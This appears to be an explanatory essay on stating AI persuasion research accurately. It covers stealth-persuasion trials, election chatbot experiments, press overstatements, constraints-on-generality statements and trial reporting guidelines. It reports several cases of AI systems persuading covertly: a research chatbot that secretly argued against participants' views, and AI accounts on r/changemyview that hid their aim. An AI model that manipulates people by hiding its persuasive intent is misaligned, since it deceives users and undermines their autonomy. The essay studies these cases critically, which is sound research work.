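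This design is suited to studying the effects of ordinary chatbot use. It can't measure the effect of a secret attempt to persuade, because the chatbot isn't making one.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Studying hidden persuasion with consent is possible if people agree to use a research chatbot and to learn some details only afterwards. The closest experiment so far is by Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions:

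| Condition | Effect on attitudes | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary chatbot for eight weeks | comparison group | |
| A chatbot that secretly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| The ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

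One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. If the three groups were the same size and Kalla's analysis reduced the noise as much as in the earlier sample size example, the standard error would be about 0.026. The hidden effect could then be zero, or as large as about 0.09, a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. The results support this for chatbots that wait for a subject to come up. They don't show that hiding the aim weakens an argument, because the two groups also differed in how much they heard about the policy. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails might not mention economic policy once in eight weeks.

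This probably also explains much of the contrast with Zurich, where the AI also hid its aim but still earned a delta on about one surviving post in seven. Those posters had raised the subject themselves and asked for counterarguments. To separate the effect of concealment from that of the amount of persuasion, researchers could have every participant discuss the same policy with the chatbot for the same length of time, and tell only a random half in advance that it would take a side.

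## How to word a finding so that it matches the evidence

Kalla's title, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gives the length of the experiment but leaves out that the chatbot argued only when the participant brought up an economic policy. Someone who reads only the title could conclude that hidden AI persuasion is harmless. Careless wording can understate the evidence for AI persuasion as well as overstate it.

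### From an observed rate to a changed election

The claims in this table run from weakest to strongest. The figures in the last two model sentences are invented, because there doesn't seem to be a published study of AI persuasion that supports either kind of claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened at a certain rate | An accurate count and a stated denominator | "The AI accounts on r/changemyview earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments." |
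| AI changed this outcome in this sample | Random assignment, a stated comparison, and little or even dropout | "Among 2,306 Americans, talking to one candidate's chatbot instead of the other's moved preferences by an average of 2.9 points." |
| The effect holds across settings | The same comparison in several settings, reported whatever the results | "The difference between the two chatbots was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland." |
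| The effect holds in a named population | A random sample of that population, or random assignment of a whole list, with outcomes for people who ignore the AI too | "Texting all of the state's registered voters would raise support for the measure by 0.3 points (0.1 to 0.5)." |
| AI changed a real result | An estimate of the votes changed, net of rival campaigns, that exceeds the margin | "The texts shifted the margin by 1,400 votes (900 to 1,900) in a race that the candidate won by 600." |

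Evidence can support one of these claims without supporting the one above it. A trial that texted a random half of a state's voter list could support a claim about that state's voters without any evidence from other states. Results from volunteers in several countries don't establish a claim about a whole population, because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

### What a scoped claim names

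A claim about an effect should name the people, the model and its version, the prompt, the comparison, the outcome, the time of measurement and the uncertainty. For the experiment on donations to Save the Children, this takes two sentences:

> Among English-speaking adults recruited through Prolific, a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised the average gift from a £1 bonus by 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) compared with a text chat with a professional canvasser. Participants chose their gifts right after the chat. When they received another bonus about four and a half months later, there was no detectable difference in giving between the two groups.

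Without the comparison, a reader couldn't tell why another article gives the AI's effect as 21.3 pence, which is the difference from a neutral chat. Without the outcome, "raises donations" could mean monthly payments from people's own bank accounts. Headlines have no room for all seven items, and the comparison and the outcome are probably the best ones to keep because changing either can change the number.

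It also helps to say which version of a manuscript a figure comes from. The June version of *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI's lead in donations was 10.8 pence and that the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The November revision gives a lead of 14.7 pence and describes the AI as more than three times as effective.

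### One in ten, and other press claims

Vanguard gives David Rand's figures of one in ten respondents for Canada and Poland and about one in 25 for the United States. It also reports his view that such effects are enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions.

Rand's figure of one in 25 appears to cover only participants who did not already support the chatbot's candidate. Myers and Rosenbluth describe the switchers as moving from not supporting that candidate to supporting them, which existing supporters could not do. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, an aggregator's excerpt from a news article and so a weak source, gives separate American figures. One in 35 people who had said they would not vote for Trump changed their minds after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and one in 21 switched after talking to the pro-Harris one. These average about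 one in 26, which fits Rand's figure. If the excerpt is right and half of the participants already supported the candidate they heard praised, one in 25 of the others is only one in 50 of all participants.

The switching rate is also a before-and-after figure. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people switch to a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot, and 30 out of a similar 1,000 switch to the same candidate after talking to the opponent's. The switching rate for the candidate's own chatbot is 10%, but the choice of chatbot made a difference of 7 percentage points.

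A more careful version would be:

> Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, some participants had a short chat with an AI that argued for a candidate they had not supported. Afterward, about one in ten of them said they would vote for that candidate. Before the 2024 American election, about one in 25 did. The experiments did not measure votes, or how many people would have switched without the chat.

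Rand's remark about voting decisions is reasonable as a conditional claim that chatbots could change many votes if many voters had such conversations and still held their new preferences on election day. The experiments provide evidence about the conversations but not about either condition.

Other press statements need smaller repairs:

- **How much of the effect lasts.** Vanguard also reports Rand as saying that around half of the effect remained after a month in Britain. The figures in the *Science* article were 36% and 42%, so "about two-fifths" would be closer.
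- **Comparison with advertisements.** Myers and Rosenbluth write that a brief conversation proved roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. The American participants all talked to a chatbot, so the figure for advertisements must come from other studies, with other people and questions. When Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot and campaign advertisements in the same experiment, the chatbot had no advantage.
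- **Votes and opinions.** The headline of Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* is about votes, but the article's first sentence is about opinions of a candidate or a policy. The British study asked only about political issues, so there was no vote for the chatbots to influence.
- **"Significantly" and "measurably".** To a statistician, a significant effect is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but most readers take the word to mean "large". "Measurably" has the same problem in the subheading of Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, which says that chatbots can measurably sway voters' choices. "By almost four points on a 100-point scale" takes only a few more words.

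Adding "may" or "could" to a claim makes it less confident but doesn't specify what it covers. Nature Asia sensibly warns that the effects might not appear in real political environments, then says that AI may affect future democratic elections. The second statement would be true whether AI changed one vote or a million.

### People, responses and official wording

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) says that the *Science* study drew on nearly 77,000 UK participants. Myers and Rosenbluth described them as nearly 77,000 British *voters*. *Science* later published a correction stating that the study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Each person gave about 1.8 responses on average, and the study included 45% fewer people than the original wording implied.

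Counting responses as people doesn't by itself bias an average effect, but it makes the sample sound more varied than it was. The later study of expert persuaders avoids this by giving both counts in its abstract, "18,978 conversations from 6,923 people."

The university's announcement also says that the study uncovers why AI persuasion works. That claim is too strong, because each prompt changed several features of the conversation at once. "The study identifies prompts that make AI more persuasive" would match the evidence.

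Developers' safety reports can also mislead readers. For example, OpenAI's score for o1 on Reddit threads looks like a ranking among human persuaders. A clearer sentence would be: "Evaluators rated a randomly chosen reply by o1 as more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply 80% to 90% of the time."

### Titles and limitations

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* is a generic, a claim about a kind of thing that doesn't give the conditions under which it is true. Wilson (2020) argues in *Constraints on generality* that misusing generics in popular science writing can erode public confidence in science, because people later discover how much the conclusions depend on conditions.

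Generics are also hard to refute. "Dogs bite" is true even though most dogs never bite anyone. Similarly, someone could defend the June title even after reading that an AI limited to human speed and length did no better than coached debaters.

When the team revised the manuscript, it changed the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and reworded the conclusion. The June version said that the findings "establish" frontier AI as a more capable conversational persuader than the best experts the team could recruit. The revised version says that frontier AI "was" more capable in text-based conversation than "the expert humans we tested". The past tense is an improvement because it limits the claim to the models and people in the study.

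*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that a title name the study design, the population, the AI tool and the comparison. The revised title gives only the comparison and the setting. A title with all four would be very long, so it seems reasonable to put the models and the population in the abstract, as long as the title doesn't contradict them.

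According to the limitations statement in the revised manuscript, the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and disabling copy and paste may have slowed the human persuaders. This wording is good because readers can see how the experiment differs from other settings and which side each difference might have hurt, so they can tell that the AI's lead could be smaller elsewhere. Readers learn almost nothing from "our results may not generalise", because it is true of every study.

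### Constraints on generality

*Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every paper reporting original research include a statement that names the populations in which its findings should hold and justifies that choice. Psychologists draw conclusions from samples of people, situations and stimuli, but few papers identify the populations those samples represent, so readers are left to assume the broadest possible generalisation. In a persuasion experiment, the stimuli include the issues, the models and the prompts.

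FORRT's glossary entry, *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, adds that if one of these statements doesn't list a condition, readers should assume the researchers think that condition doesn't matter. A statement that limits a finding to British adults and text chats but doesn't mention the model therefore implies that another model would produce the same result.

The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* recommends giving theoretical or empirical reasons for expecting results to vary with the sample. Hackenburg's team has such evidence. In the June version, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial support for the policy and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. The lead was also larger for people who knew less about the issue, and it ranged from 3.0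 to 9.6 points across the ten issues.

A statement for the comparison with professional canvassers might read:

> We expect an AI to be more persuasive than a professional canvasser in text conversations about a national policy with adults who have agreed to take part in a study. The AI's advantage should be larger among people who oppose the policy or know little about it, and smaller if the AI has to write at human length and speed. We have no evidence about spoken conversations or about people who would refuse to take part. We have no reason to think that the result depends on participants' age or sex.

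Such statements also help when a later study gets a different result. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), a follow-up by the same three psychologists, points out that people can interpret differences in procedure flexibly after the fact. Suppose another team repeats the experiment with Irish adults and finds no lead for the AI. The statement above covers Irish adults who agree to take part, so the new result would count against it. Without that statement, the original researchers could more easily dismiss the result by saying that Ireland is different.

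Researchers should justify the limits they put on a finding. Otherwise, they could protect themselves by wording it so narrowly that no other study could contradict it. If a team says its finding applies only to Britain, it should explain what about Britain is likely to make the difference.

### What the 2026 trial guidelines allow researchers to conclude

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a May 2026 paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles are the kinds of validity from Shadish, Cook and Campbell. The fifth covers transparency, repeatability and verification. The framework includes a table of what each principle does and doesn't allow researchers to conclude, which looks like this when applied to persuasion:

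| Principle | What researchers can conclude if the study satisfies it | What they still can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The change was in the thing named, such as support for a policy | That AI caused it, or that another measure would show the same |
| Internal validity | Assignment to the AI caused the difference, for these people over this period | How the AI did it, whether the effect lasts, or whether another version of the model would have it |
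| External validity | The effect holds for the named people, settings and AI systems | That it holds for everyone or for future models |
| Statistical conclusion validity | There is an effect of roughly this size, with this much uncertainty | That it matters in practice, or that a non-significant result means no effect |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Other people can check the work | That the finding is correct |

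Strength in one row can't make up for weakness in another. The framework also provides a fill-in sentence for reporting a result, with spaces for the population and task, the AI condition, the estimated change and its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. It ends with a statement that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. The framework suggests that a claim that doesn't fit the sentence usually goes beyond what the study found. The two-sentence claim about donations fits, but "Chatbots are swaying voters" doesn't because it gives no comparison or study period.

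The framework has four levels for the fifth principle. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and materials, and then have an independent party confirm that these are complete. At the fourth level, other people repeat the work by rerunning the same analysis, analysing the same data differently or collecting new data. The strength of a causal claim should depend on which level the study has reached. The Zurich researchers abandoned their dataset, so their Reddit results can't get past the first level.

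The framework cites research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. Effects in replications with new data were typically less than half the original size. "AI persuaded people more than canvassers did" is therefore a safer claim than "AI persuaded people 5.9 points more". The 5.9-point estimate may shrink less than most in a replication, because the study was large and preregistered.

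### The 0.005 threshold

The framework recommends *p* < 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05. It also prefers labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" to "significant" and "non-significant". In the AI persuasion result, an effect of 1.9 points remained after five to ten months, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. That interval implies a *p*-value of about 0.01, which the framework would treat as suggestive evidence that some of the effect lasts.

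The case for the stricter threshold is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 0.05 threshold:

| Threshold | True effects found | False alarms | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.005, with the same sample sizes | 50 | 4 or 5 | 8% |

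The 0.005 threshold is disputed. In the table, it removes about 40 false alarms but misses another 30 true effects, unless researchers recruit many more people. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A journalist announcing a new danger should worry about false alarms, while a developer testing whether a model can talk people out of taking their medicine should worry more about missing a real effect. For that developer, 0.005 would be a bad rule for deciding that the model is safe. In both cases, the estimate and its interval are more useful than the label "significant".

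Another limit is that the framework focuses on human performance, such as how well people write code with an AI's help, and some of its advice doesn't suit persuasion. One of its suggestions is to offer the control group access to the AI afterwards, which would be a questionable benefit if the AI was meant to change their political views.

Its advice on sample size could also mislead persuasion researchers. Where a field has no benchmarks, it suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 7.5 points, more than twice the 2.9-point difference between the two chatbots in the American presidential experiment. Detecting 7.5 points at the 0.005 threshold takes about 300 people per group, but detecting 2.9 points takes about 2,000.

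The framework doesn't cover observational studies or natural experiments. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research. It recommends expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses the framework to design studies or make policy. For now, the table and the fill-in sentence are probably the most useful parts because they take almost no effort to use.

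### When a decision can't wait

Someone worried about AI persuasion could object that strict wording delays action on a real risk. Trials that measure effects on whole populations are slow and sometimes too large to run. If regulators waited for one before every decision, they might never act. Readers may also take "we don't know whether this applies to voters" to mean "this doesn't apply to voters".

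Nobody should have to establish a claim about a whole population before acting, and careful wording doesn't require it. A company or government can act on a range of possible effects and a list of assumptions without claiming to know the true effect.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to stop its chatbot from recommending candidates in a state where 2 million people will vote. It assumes that 8% of voters, or 160,000, will use the chatbot for election information, and that half of those would otherwise vote for the candidate expected to win by 8,000 votes. Each person who switches to the opponent changes the margin by two votes, so the lead would disappear if 4,000 of these 80,000 people, or 5%, switched.

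In Lin's experiments, about 4% of such people switched in the United States and about 10% in Canada and Poland. Those chatbots had instructions to persuade, so ordinary recommendations may have much less effect. But the company can't rule out 5%, and turning off recommendations for a few weeks has few drawbacks, so it could reasonably do that. If the expected margin were 80,000 votes, half of the 80,000 people would have to switch to close it, which is five times the highest rate in the experiments. The company would then need another reason to act, such as concern about the accuracy of the recommendations.

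The company can explain its decision without claiming that its chatbot changes votes. It could say publicly, "We don't know how much our recommendations affect voters. We have turned them off because an effect within the range seen in experiments could change the result of a close race." Someone who disagrees can challenge the 8%, the 5% or the assumption that every switch would favour the same candidate.

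This approach can fail if the range is too narrow. People in the experiments had one short conversation, and someone who uses a chatbot every day might change more. A cautious decision-maker could double the highest rate and see whether the decision changes. If the proposed measure is expensive or restricts political speech, the decision may have to wait for better evidence than a rough range.

Exaggeration can also delay action. If researchers say chatbots are deciding elections and later studies find small effects, people may take the next warning less seriously, even if the models have become much more persuasive by then.
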